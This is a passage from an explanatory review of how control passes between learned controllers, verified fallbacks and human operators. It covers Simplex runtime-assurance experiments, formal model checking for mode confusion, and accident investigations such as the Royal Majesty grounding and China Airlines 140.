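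They also retrained the network before its return. While the fallback is driving, the network goes on producing commands that don't reach the motors. A simulator works out where each command would have led, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have triggered a forward switch. In 10,000 simulated rover runs, a forward switch occurred in 456, and the fallback drove for 70,974 steps in total, or about 16 seconds per affected run. The researchers then tested the network without any fallback from 1,000 starting points:

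| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Gave a command that would trigger a forward switch | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because the updates came from places where the rover had got into trouble. But the 12 obstacles never moved, so the network may have partly learned this particular course.

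Their second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the fallback turns the pump off. The researchers deliberately stopped the network's training early. A forward switch occurred in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone, the original network left the recoverable region in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The improvement is large, but the original network performed very poorly and the patient model was simplified.

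### Putting the delay on the return switch

As with the drone near the wall, switching back to the AI controller late only reduces performance, while switching to the fallback late can cause a crash. Suppose the rover's AI controller had to stay in control for at least half a second at a time. A rover moving at top speed 0.42 m from a wall could travel another 0.40 m before the fallback was allowed to brake, and would hit the wall.

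Phan and colleagues point out that the condition for returning control to the AI controller does not affect safety. The decision module checks every command, however recently the AI controller regained control, so a badly chosen return condition causes chattering and lost time but not a collision. Dwell time and hysteresis therefore belong on the switch back to the AI controller.

The argument holds only if the fallback can keep the machine safe for as long as necessary. A stationary rover can wait all day, but a hovering drone will run out of battery. The artificial pancreas is a harder case, since blood sugar may keep rising while the pump is off. Its recoverable region excludes only low blood sugar, so a patient could be formally "safe" with a reading far above the healthy range. Machines like the drone and the pancreas need either a more capable fallback or a limit on how long they wait.

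In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) set widely separated switching thresholds for a real pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. Their monitor calculates an instability index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback takes over from the neural network at 1 and returns control only below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the distance from balance, the fallback has to bring the pendulum to within about a third of the distance from balance to the edge. In their example, the pendulum is pushed and moves towards instability under the network's control, the fallback recovers it, and the network resumes control. The researchers chose 0.1 by trial and don't compare the number of switches under other values.

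Waiting can also use up everything that the AI controller has to offer. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), a delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The researchers ran about 1.19 million simulations of the fallback, a simple path-following program limited to 0.5 metres a second, and found that its slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds. They made this the minimum time under the fallback after every forward switch. They then tested eight controllers in Gazebo, a simulator with realistic physics, running each one 30 times on two tracks. The results on the track with square corners were:

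| Controller | Largest distance from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained AI alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained AI with Simplex | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Undertrained AI alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained AI with Simplex | 0.936 | 0.500 |

Simplex kept both AI controllers within the limit, but the resulting speed was almost exactly the fallback's. The layout of the track explains this. At 0.5 metres a second, 12.45 seconds of driving covers more than 6 metres, and the straight segments are only 7.5 to 10 metres long. If Simplex takes control from the AI controller at a corner, the AI controller drives little of the next straight. On a gently curving track, the fully trained controller drove at the same speed with Simplex as without it, because the decision module hardly ever had to step in.

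The table also shows that estimates of the recoverable region can be wrong. Jäger and colleagues had calculated that the fallback would keep the robot from straying more than 0.681 m, but the undertrained controller with Simplex reached 0.936 m. The sharp corners created situations that the researchers' 1.19 million simulations had not covered. The robot stayed within 1 m only because their limit left some room to spare.

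### Filters, blends and smooth handovers

Engineers can also avoid a full change of controller by using a safety filter, which alters each command from the AI controller only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of a safe set. For example, a filter might limit a drone's speed towards a wall to half the remaining distance per second, which is 1 metre per second at 2 metres from the wall and 0.25 metres per second at 0.5 metres. The filter would leave slower commands unchanged.

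*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews such alternatives before arguing for Simplex. According to the review, small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the filter's constraint on and off repeatedly. The commands then chatter and wear out the motors, even though no controller has formally handed over to another. For some machines, the filter must also solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step, and it may find no solution or not finish in time. The review draws on earlier papers and does not measure how often these problems occur.

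How often a filter has to intervene also depends on how the AI controller was trained. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for simulated machines with a safety layer that replaced individual unsafe commands with those of a simple backup. With one training method, the layer replaced the best cart-pole controller's commands 0.04% of the time. With another, it never had to replace a command from any controller on the three simpler machines. With a third, PPO, the pendulum controllers either acted as often as they could or "thrashed" against the safety layer.

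Phan and colleagues found that a filter can prevent learning. They trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, they replaced each unsafe command with the fallback's command and trained the network on the replacement, so the training data left out the network's mistakes. Those networks later left the recoverable region in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average. Networks that were penalized for their own unsafe commands completed all 1,000 tests of 500 steps.

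Blending mixes the two controllers' outputs, with more weight on the fallback as danger increases. This avoids abrupt changes, which can do harm. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, cite a pacemaker whose two controllers pace the heart at 65 and 120 beats a minute. A sudden switch between them could make the patient dizzy. The researchers built a small car that blends the steering of a neural network with that of a conventional lane-detection program. A learning algorithm settled on giving the network about 95% of the weight on straights and 80% in curves. The car left the track 60% less often than with the network alone. The researchers recommend the method only where an occasional violation is tolerable, because blending never gives a verified controller full control.

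A blend can also bring the machine to rest where neither controller would. Take the earlier drone, whose AI controller flies towards a wall at 2 metres a second while the fallback backs away at 1 metre a second. If the fallback's weight rises smoothly as the drone approaches, the two commands cancel when that weight reaches two thirds. The drone no longer chatters, but it hovers there indefinitely. Jäger and colleagues call such points unintended equilibria. Blending can be worse with steering, because if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, their average steers into the tree.

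In bumpless transfer, the incoming controller still takes over fully, but it avoids a jump by starting from the outgoing controller's last output and moving gradually to its own. This suits the return switch well. On a forward switch, however, the fallback would start with a command close to the one the decision module has just rejected. If the rover's brakes took half a second to reach full force, it would need 0.38 m to stop from top speed instead of 0.20 m. Engineers can allow for this by making the forward switch 18 cm earlier, but this leaves the AI controller less room.

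### From ideal models to real robots

The 2026 path-tracking study tests how well a recoverable region calculated from equations works on a physical robot. Jäger and colleagues replaced the 12.45-second wait with a condition on the state, and gave the robot two fallbacks instead of one. The first drives at up to 1 metre a second and can recover from more states, while the second drives at up to 1.5 metres a second and usually recovers faster. The AI controller may continue as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the robot may change only to a faster fallback, so it cannot chatter.

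The researchers computed the regions in advance, with separate regions for different path curvatures. This took about 100 minutes for each fallback design. While driving, the decision module uses only the curvatures just ahead, which gives a larger region than one that must hold for every possible bend.

To provoke forward switches, the researchers reversed the active controller's steering. In simulations using the same equations as the region calculations, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. With two fallbacks available, the AI controller could stray 0.44 m on average before a fallback took over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when only one or the other was available. The researchers then ran tests in the Gazebo simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally on the real robot. The ranges below cover the different fallbacks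 and settings.

| How far ahead the decision module looks | Largest distance from path, ideal model (m) | Gazebo, circular track (m) | Real robot, circular tracks (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.96–0.98 | 1.84–3.28 | 5.40–11.44 |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.02–1.22 | 1.32–2.31 |
| 0.50 s | Not tested | 0.67–0.81 | 0.62–1.11 |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.40–0.47 | 0.42–0.68 |

A design that was safe in every ideal simulation let the real robot go more than 11 m off its path. The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration, so the real fallback takes longer to take effect than calculated. Looking further ahead compensates for this delay by making the forward switch earlier. But the researchers found how far ahead to look by trial, so the evidence that the real robot is safe comes from those trials and not from the original proof.

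At 0.75 seconds, the robot stayed within the limit in all 70 interventions. If the interventions were independent, this is still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. At 0.5 seconds, each fallback was safe on its own, but with both in use the robot exceeded 1 m three times in 43 interventions. This happened when it changed directly to the faster fallback in the middle of a recovery, a switch the researchers had added to speed up recovery.

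In this study, the AI controller regains control when a Lyapunov-style energy function falls below a threshold. The researchers argue that no dwell time is needed after that, because the function guarantees stability under any switching. This guarantee holds only for controllers that lower the function, and nobody has shown that the AI controller does, so the robot relies on the forward check for protection.

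The researchers also tried stricter return thresholds, at 80% and 90% of the original, and found no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed from the path. This is weaker evidence against hysteresis than it appears, because the return region is already much smaller than the recoverable region, so every version had a band between the two switches. They also report only distances from the path, and chattering would show up mainly in the number of switches.

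A short wait has the advantage that the AI controller regains control sooner after a false alarm. On one circular track, the navigation software replanned the path, the estimated curvature jumped, and the decision module activated the fallback for one step of 0.05 seconds. Under the 2025 rule, this false alarm would have kept the AI controller out for 12.45 seconds.

Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, well within the 50 available per step. The margin was smaller on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, where the slowest complete cycle of the neural network and its communication took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. Their monitor therefore also switches to the fallback if the network's command is late.

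In a last test, Jäger and colleagues had a neural network drive the robot on an urban course, with a 0.6-second lookahead. The fallback took over three times in three runs, for about a second at most, not counting activations at the start and end, which the researchers attribute to breaks in the path. The robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. This is encouraging, but three runs with a well-behaved network are a much less severe test of the decision module than the reversed steering was.

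### Learned controllers on a cart-pole

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, had similar trouble moving controllers for a cart with a hinged pole from simulation to hardware. One learned controller swings the pole up and another balances it, so neither is a verified fallback, but the switching problem is much the same.

The researchers' first swing-up controller worked in simulation but broke the real cart's plastic wheels in under two seconds. At one point, its voltage went from −6.5 to +9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. This chattering occurred inside a single controller, so no rule about handovers would prevent it. They added a filter to smooth the voltage and retrained the controller with slightly varied motor properties.

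They first let the balancing controller take over only within its calculated region of stability. This proved too restrictive, so they widened the region and made the switching signal fall more slowly than it rose. This kept the balancing controller active during brief excursions outside the region, without a fixed dwell time. After this tuning, the pole typically took 15 to 40 seconds to reach a stable upright position, and the system could recover when a harder tap knocked the pole down.

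Only one of the trained swing-up controllers succeeded in the lab. Another had reached the upright position in all 100 simulated runs with moderate noise, but on the real cart the pole swung for 200 seconds without entering the region where the balancing controller could take over. A strict switching condition can therefore keep the switch from happening at all, even though it prevents chattering.

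### When the equations are unknown

These designs depend on a model of the machine, and the robot tests show how much damage a slightly wrong model can do. Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, prove that an algorithm can learn from data how long to stay in each mode. One of their motivating examples is a doctor who moves a patient between treatments without knowing in advance how the patient will respond to each. Switching too early could be dangerous, and waiting too long gives worse results.

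Their algorithm has a known stabilising fallback for every mode. It uses the learned controller for a mode only after collecting enough data there to certify that controller, and it calculates the minimum time to stay in a mode from its current estimates and the mode that comes next. The switch to the learned controller therefore depends on evidence about the controller itself, whereas the robots' return conditions depend mostly on whether the machine is in a safe enough state.

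The performance lost by not knowing the equations grows roughly with the number of switches to the power of three quarters, plus a term for switches that increase the loss from later ones. Leaving that term aside, sixteen times as many switches means eight times the loss, or half as much per switch. The proof covers only linear systems and requires a reasonable first estimate of each mode's behaviour, so it doesn't yet apply to a neural network driving a robot over slippery ground.

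### A person beside the robot

Almost none of these tests involves a person in the switching. The exception uses a second machine that Nesti and colleagues built, a rover that drives along a corridor. When an obstacle is very close, the rover stops, and a human operator has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. In one test the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, which triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds. They measured the rover's reaction, but not whether the operator understood why it had stopped or checked that the way was clear.

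Some features that make switching stable could make the active mode harder to recognise. With a single threshold, an observer could in principle tell from a rover's speed and distance which controller is driving. With hysteresis, either controller could be driving Phan and colleagues' rover when it is 0.6 m from a wall at top speed, depending on what happened earlier. If the return to the AI controller depends on a simulation of the next *T* steps, the observer would have to know the result of a calculation inside the computer. Retraining may also change how the AI controller behaves when it regains control. These difficulties could matter a great deal to an operator who has to decide whether to intervene, though not to a passer-by who only needs the robot to stop in time.

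The difficulty is greater when the fallback is a person. The recoverable region is valid only if the fallback acts at the next step. If the rover's fallback were an operator who needed two seconds to react, the rover would travel another 1.6 m at top speed before braking. The forward switch would then have to happen 2.01 m from the obstacle, just beyond the 2 m range of the rover's sensors. Engineers also cannot verify in advance what an operator will do after taking over, although they can do so for a program that only brakes.

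## Formal models that search for mode confusion

An operator who cannot tell which controller is driving a robot, or what would cause a switch to another, will sometimes predict the robot's behaviour wrongly. Before anyone uses a design, researchers can check it for such problems by comparing the machine's rules with the user's understanding of them.

### Comparing two state diagrams

A state diagram lists the states a machine can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Researchers draw a second, usually simpler diagram of the user's mental model, which is the user's understanding of how the machine works. They feed the same events to both diagrams and look for a point where the two predict different behaviour. A program called a model checker tries every possible sequence of events and prints any that leads to a mismatch.

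A user's mental model can leave out details of the system without being faulty, as long as those details don't affect the user's predictions. The analysis searches for simplifications that make a prediction wrong.

Manufacturers usually look for these problems by having test pilots fly simulated missions. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) accepts that a test pilot resembles a real user more closely than a diagram does. But pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences, while a model checker covers them all. Rushby argues that in hardware design, searching a simplified model completely has generally exposed more faults than testing part of the real system.

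### A cruise control example

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) analyses an incident in which Degani was the driver. On a rainy night, Degani set the cruise control in traffic moving at about 40 mph. When the rain stopped and traffic sped up, Degani pressed the accelerator to drive at 60 mph. After some 10 miles at this speed, Degani had forgotten about the cruise control and lifted off the accelerator on an exit ramp, expecting the car to coast down to a low speed. Just below 40 mph the cruise control cut in, and Degani lost control of the car as it entered an intersection, where there were no other cars.

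The system has five states:

| State | Cruise control | Who controls the speed | Main events that change the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver | Switching on leads to 2 |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Driver | Pressing "set speed" leads to 5 |
| 3 | On, speed stored, disengaged | Driver | Pressing "resume" leads to 5 |
| 4 | Engaged but overridden | Driver, with the accelerator | Slowing to the set speed leads to 5, braking to 3 |
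| 5 | Engaged and active | Cruise control | Pressing the accelerator leads to 4, braking to 3 |

Switching off leads back to state 1 from anywhere. Running the machine's diagram next to the driver's beliefs gives this sequence:

| Event | Machine's state | What the driver believes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver sets the speed at 40 mph | 5 | The cruise control is active |
| Driver accelerates to 60 mph | 4 | The cruise control is overridden |
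| Driver covers 10 miles and forgets | 4 | The car is in ordinary manual driving |
| Driver releases the accelerator | 4 | The car will keep slowing down |
| Speed falls to 40 mph | 5 | The car will keep slowing down |

The driver's belief was wrong for miles, but the two diagrams predicted the same behaviour until the speed fell to 40 mph. The system then changed from state 4 to state 5, the only change it makes automatically.

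Andre and Degani argue that users should be able to predict a machine's behaviour from what it displays, without remembering what they did earlier. This car had no cruise control light, and its switch was "on" in both state 2 and state 4. When the driver releases the accelerator, the car slows down in state 2, but in state 4 it slows only to 40 mph and then holds that speed. Even a driver who knew the design perfectly could not tell from the controls which would happen.

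### What the interface has to show

Degani and Michael Heymann developed this reasoning into a general test of whether an interface shows users enough information for their task. The test starts with the states that users must tell apart to do that task. A driver, for example, needs to know whether the car is controlling its own speed, but not how it adjusts the throttle. The test then compares the machine's diagram with a user's model that relies only on what the interface displays, and checks for three faults. In an error state, the user's model gives the wrong mode. In a blocking state, the machine can make a mode change that the user's model lacks. In an augmenting state, the user's model contains a change that the machine can't make. If none of these can occur, a user who follows the model can always predict the next mode in as much detail as the task requires.

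If the car's designers added a light that is on whenever the cruise control is engaged, the driver could tell state 2 from state 4 and predict what happens after releasing the accelerator. States 2 and 3 would still look identical, but pressing "resume" engages the cruise control only in state 3. Displaying the stored speed as well would remove this ambiguity. States 4 and 5 would still look the same, but the driver can tell them apart by feeling whether they are pressing the accelerator.

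A design can pass this test even if nobody looks at the light, because the test checks only that the necessary information is available. Availability is a much weaker property than mode awareness.

### The MD-88 altitude deviation

Rushby applied model checking to an error that an airline crew made in a flight simulator during a NASA study. In that study, 22 crews flew realistic two-hour missions, and one climbed through its assigned altitude of 5,000 feet.

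The captain had entered 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture function. While this function is armed, the pilot can change how the aircraft climbs and the aircraft will still level off at the chosen altitude. But shortly before the aircraft reaches that altitude, the autopilot enters a levelling mode, labelled ALT CAP, and disarms the capture function. The aircraft still levels off, provided nobody changes the mode.

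Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered the levelling mode by itself. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to adjust the climb rate, which also put the autopilot back into a climbing mode. The capture function was no longer armed, so the autopilot would not stop the climb. The only sign of this was that one window on the display had gone blank. Passing 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm", and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

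Rushby wrote the autopilot as two variables, the climbing mode and whether capture was armed. A third variable represented a plausible pilot's belief that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot disarms it. Rushby then had Murφ, a model checker from Stanford, search for any state in which the aircraft would level off but the pilot didn't expect it to, or the reverse. In 0.24 seconds it found this path:

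| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects to level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Climbing | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling | No | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Climbing | No | Yes |

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Everett Palmer of NASA had already analysed the incident by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft actually holds its altitude. When Rushby made this change, Murφ found that a pilot who paused the climb by pressing "altitude hold" would now disarm capture without expecting to. Rushby changed the design so that holding only suspends capture, but Murφ found another problem. Pressing the capture button during levelling disarmed capture, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. After Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling, Murφ searched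 all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

These repairs have drawbacks that the model can't detect. A button that does nothing may confuse a pilot. Leveson and Palmer also warned that their change might need hysteresis to prevent rapid "ping-ponging" between modes. If capture stays armed when a pilot selects a new climb rate close to the target altitude, the autopilot could return to levelling almost at once. Rushby's model contains no altitudes or times, so it could not reveal this rapid switching. A repair for mode confusion therefore needs a separate stability check.

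Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time, which produced many mismatches. When he added a light showing whether capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action, the mismatches no longer affected the pilot's own actions. But the light would not have helped the captain in the simulator, who acted a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon for anyone to have read it and reacted. Changing the autopilot's rules therefore offers much better protection here than improving its display.

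### Design features that invite mode confusion

Guessing what pilots believe is the most debatable part of this method. Leveson and colleagues avoided it by listing features of the machine that had caused confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, names six categories of these features and illustrates two of them with a partly invented flight management system based on the pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner.

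| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Indirect mode change | The system stops an aircraft's descent because it is too fast, without any command from the pilot |
| Ambiguous interface | A remote control's mute button doesn't silence the television while the remote is set to control the video recorder |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Pilots must respond when the aircraft is too fast, but the system corrects the speed itself when it is too slow |
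| Unintended side effect | Adjusting the MD-88's climb rate also cancels its levelling-off |
| Operator authority limit | A limit that prevents dangerous manoeuvres also blocks one that the pilot needs in an emergency |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The result of pressing a switch depends on a setting shown only on the copilot's display |

Indirect mode changes are central because they can make a user's correct belief wrong while the user does nothing. They started the trouble in the cruise control and the MD-88, and contributed to several airline accidents. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) points out that designers can't eliminate them without losing the benefits of automation. Designers can still make these changes visible and limit how much they alter the effect of the user's next action.

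Computers can search for several of these features without a mental model. Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, applied a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to a simplified business-jet guidance system. They used it to try to prove that the mode never changes without an action by the crew, which they expected to be false. Each point where the proof failed identified an indirect mode change. In one case, excessive speed caused the system to change the active modes and turn on a display that the crew had switched off.

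Joshi and colleagues used the same approach on a similar system to find every way of entering "roll" mode, a default that pilots never select directly. They began with 19 known ways. They found that some of these had exceptions, such as when a pilot pressed another switch at the same instant, and discovered two ways that people familiar with the system had missed.

Joshi and colleagues also examined the switch for the flight director, a display that gives pilots steering guidance. Whether pressing it turned off the mode indicators depended partly on the other pilot's flight director, whose status appeared only on the other pilot's screen. They call this a hidden mode, though probably not a serious one. Yet they proved that any two different combinations of modes produce different displays. Both findings are correct, because such a proof covers only the states included in its definition of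 "modes", and this definition left out the other pilot's flight director.

### Models of a driver's changing belief

A state diagram can show that a driver may hold a wrong belief, but it contains no probabilities. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* adds them by using a hidden Markov model. Such a model describes a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, while an observer sees only signals that depend on the state. Here, the states are the car's modes and the signals are the driver's beliefs. Each mode has a probability of changing to every other mode and of producing each possible belief.

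The framework distinguishes two kinds of wrong belief. In a miss, the driver believes that the automation is on when it is off, and so fails to act. In a false alarm, the driver believes that action is needed although the automation is on. A miss is usually more dangerous because nobody is doing the task.

In the version of the Tesla Model S described, for example, pulling a lever once started adaptive cruise control, and pulling it twice in quick succession also started automatic steering. If the car registered only one of the two pulls, the driver might wrongly believe that it was steering. A driver who turned the wheel to take over might also believe that the car was fully manual when the cruise control was still on.

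As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each minute automatic steering has a 2% chance of switching off if it is on, and an 18% chance of coming back on if it is off. In the long run it is off for 0.02/(0.02 + 0.18), or 10%, of the time. If drivers believe it is on during 15% of that time, these misses take up 1.5% of the drive, or 54 seconds an hour. Suppose also that drivers believe the steering is off during 1% of the time it is on. They then believe it is on for 90.6% of the drive, and are wrong for about 1/60 of that time.

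The basic model treats belief as depending only on the current mode, so the driver in effect forms a new belief at every step. With these numbers, the chance of being wrong for five minutes in a row while the steering is off would be 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. Real mistakes last much longer, as in the ten miles with the forgotten cruise control. The framework can partly correct this by splitting a mode according to how the driver entered it. For example, "cruise control after a failed double pull" can have a much higher probability of a wrong belief than cruise control that the driver chose. Researchers then have to estimate more probabilities from what drivers do.

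### Assumed users and real users

Without measured probabilities, a model checker treats a sequence that happens on every trip the same as one that might never happen. The number of faults it finds does not measure danger either. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) reports 23 transitions whose outcome was not uniquely determined, all of which came from three ambiguities in the system. It also reports poor communication of the system's internal state in 52 transitions.

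The assumed mental model may also differ from what users believe. In Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe's *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, 202 airline pilots explained five cases of unexpected behaviour by aircraft automation. Between 19% and 86% of the answers were complete and correct, depending on the case, so a single diagram can't represent all pilots. Rushby argues that the method looks for error-prone designs and doesn't need to reproduce any particular pilot's thinking. A design that contradicts a reasonable expectation drawn from its own training material is worth fixing even if some pilots already understand how it behaves. This justifies fixing the faults that the method finds, but when it finds none, pilots who hold a different model may still be confused.

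Researchers can also ask users what they believe about the machine. Bredereke's *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* describes a check of an autonomous wheelchair that compared a mental model from a user interview with a machine model reconstructed from the wheelchair's program code. Together, the two models took 1,200 lines in a formal language. The comparison accounted for what the user could perceive and covered both what the machine might do and what it might refuse to do.

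These diagrams leave out some causes of confusion. Rushby notes that the method doesn't cover a pilot who has trouble recalling the right mental model or has too much to attend to. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with a simulation of pilots and automation over time. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a broader method of risk analysis that includes organisations and their safety culture.

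### Learned controllers and the software around them

Model checkers need a limited number of states, and a neural network that drives from camera images doesn't have a small state diagram. Rushby describes tens of millions of states as routine for model checkers, but the number of possible greyscale images of only 80 by 60 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 11,000 digits.

One response is to learn a smaller diagram from the machine's observed behaviour. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) takes this approach for systems that combine people, software and physical machinery, and *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) also uses it. A diagram learned from examples can miss behaviour that never occurred in them, so a search of the diagram may not cover everything the machine can do.

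For many designs, though, engineers can check for mode confusion without a diagram of the network. The rules that decide which controller is active, what the display shows and what each button does are ordinary software, and a model checker can search them as it searched the MD-88's autopilot. Rushby's model allowed events in physically impossible orders, because a design with no mismatch under such loose assumptions has none under stricter ones. Engineers can likewise assume that an AI controller might issue any command at any moment. The event "the monitor rejects a command" can then occur at any time, and the model doesn't need to include the network's inner workings.

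When the rover in the Simplex tests is at top speed, such a model would need to track only which controller is active and whether the distance to an obstacle is below, between or above the two switching thresholds, which makes six combinations. Because of the hysteresis, a display that showed only distance would fail Degani and Heymann's test. Adding a light showing which controller is active would fix this.

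Checking the switching rules does not cover what the AI controller does while it is in charge. An operator could know that the neural network is driving and exactly what would make it hand over control, but not know which way it will turn around the next obstacle.

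## What accident investigations found

Model checkers search a design for confusion it could cause, while accident investigators work backwards from a wreck to what people believed, using recorders, switch positions and testimony. Most of the automation in the accidents below is conventional rather than AI, and some is decades old, but control passed between a capable system, a fallback and people in much the same ways.

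### Fallbacks that nobody noticed

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose cable. The ship's autopilot followed a planned route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the antenna cable began to fail, and the receiver fell back to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed alone and so ignores sideways drift. Over the next 33 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship west at an average of about half a knot.

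The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps and then showed "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high. It could also have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The officers knew what the codes meant. They testified that they never saw them, although they plotted the ship's position every hour from coordinates on the same unit.

The autopilot did not detect the change either. The receiver marked its positions as invalid with a status code, whereas the autopilot's manufacturer expected a receiver without satellite data to send empty fields or stop transmitting. The two manufacturers had interpreted the same industry standard differently.

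The autopilot also had an alarm for bad positions, but it could not work during the fallback. The autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data, the two results agreed however far the ship drifted. A comparison with the ship's second receiver, which used radio signals from land, would have exposed the error. The navigator expected the two receivers to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda, so an alarm comparing them would have needed a wide limit. But at half a knot of drift, even a two-mile limit would have triggered it within about six hours.

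The officers had learned from earlier voyages to expect a more obvious failure. Satellite reception had sometimes become unreliable for a few minutes. The map on the radar screen then jumped about, which the officers called "chopping", and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. The crew complained much less after the owner moved the antenna in February 1995. In effect, the officers recognised the fallback by its instability, but the map stayed steady when the receiver settled into dead reckoning for good. Hysteresis and dwell time also remove this kind of clue, because they reduce rapid switching.

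Several other checks failed because people trusted the same GPS receiver. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where the GPS position led him to expect one, and assumed it was the right buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. The depth alarm did not depend on GPS and could have provided as much as 40 minutes' warning, but it was still set to zero, its harbour setting.

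Eastern Air Lines 401 crashed near Miami on 29 December 1972 after a similar change. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 2,000 feet while the crew investigated a landing-gear light. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report. Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA, Miami, Florida*, the three crew members and another person in the cockpit became engrossed in the problem. The aircraft descended slowly into the Everglades, and 101 of the 176 people on board died.

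According to Code7700, an aviation training site, a 15-pound push on the control wheel was enough to release altitude hold. The autopilot stayed on but reverted to holding the nose at a constant angle. One of the pilots probably pushed the wheel by accident. According to Pilotfriend, a flying website, the captain's autopilot computer released altitude hold at 15 pounds and the first officer's at 20, so a 17-pound push on the captain's wheel could have released the mode while the first officer's panel still showed it as active.

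In both accidents, the fallback at first behaved almost exactly like the mode it replaced. The ship kept its heading and the aircraft kept flying smoothly. Engineers use bumpless transfer to prevent jolts during handovers and so protect the machine, but in these accidents a jolt might have made somebody look at the instruments.

### Wrong beliefs about the mode

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots set their descent with a knob that controlled either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. On the display, "−3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees and "−33" meant a rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At approach speed, a 3.3-degree path takes an aircraft down at roughly 800 feet a minute, so the A320 descended about four times too fast.

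The French commission of inquiry concluded in 1993 that the crew had most probably entered a number meant for one mode while the other was active, though it could not rule out a fault in the control panel. If the crew did so, it was a simple mode error.

The crew of China Airlines 140, approaching Nagoya in an Airbus A300 on 26 April 1994, knew which mode was active but did not get out of it. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission described the sequence in its 1996 report. The first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The captain noticed and told him to cancel it. With go-around mode still active, the crew engaged the autopilot, and the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to continue the descent.

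The autopilot responded to the push by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to bring the nose up. For about half a minute, the pilot and the autopilot largely cancelled each other out, like two blended controllers with opposite aims. By then the stabiliser was close to its limit. When the captain took over and the engines went to high thrust, the nose rose to more than 50 degrees. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

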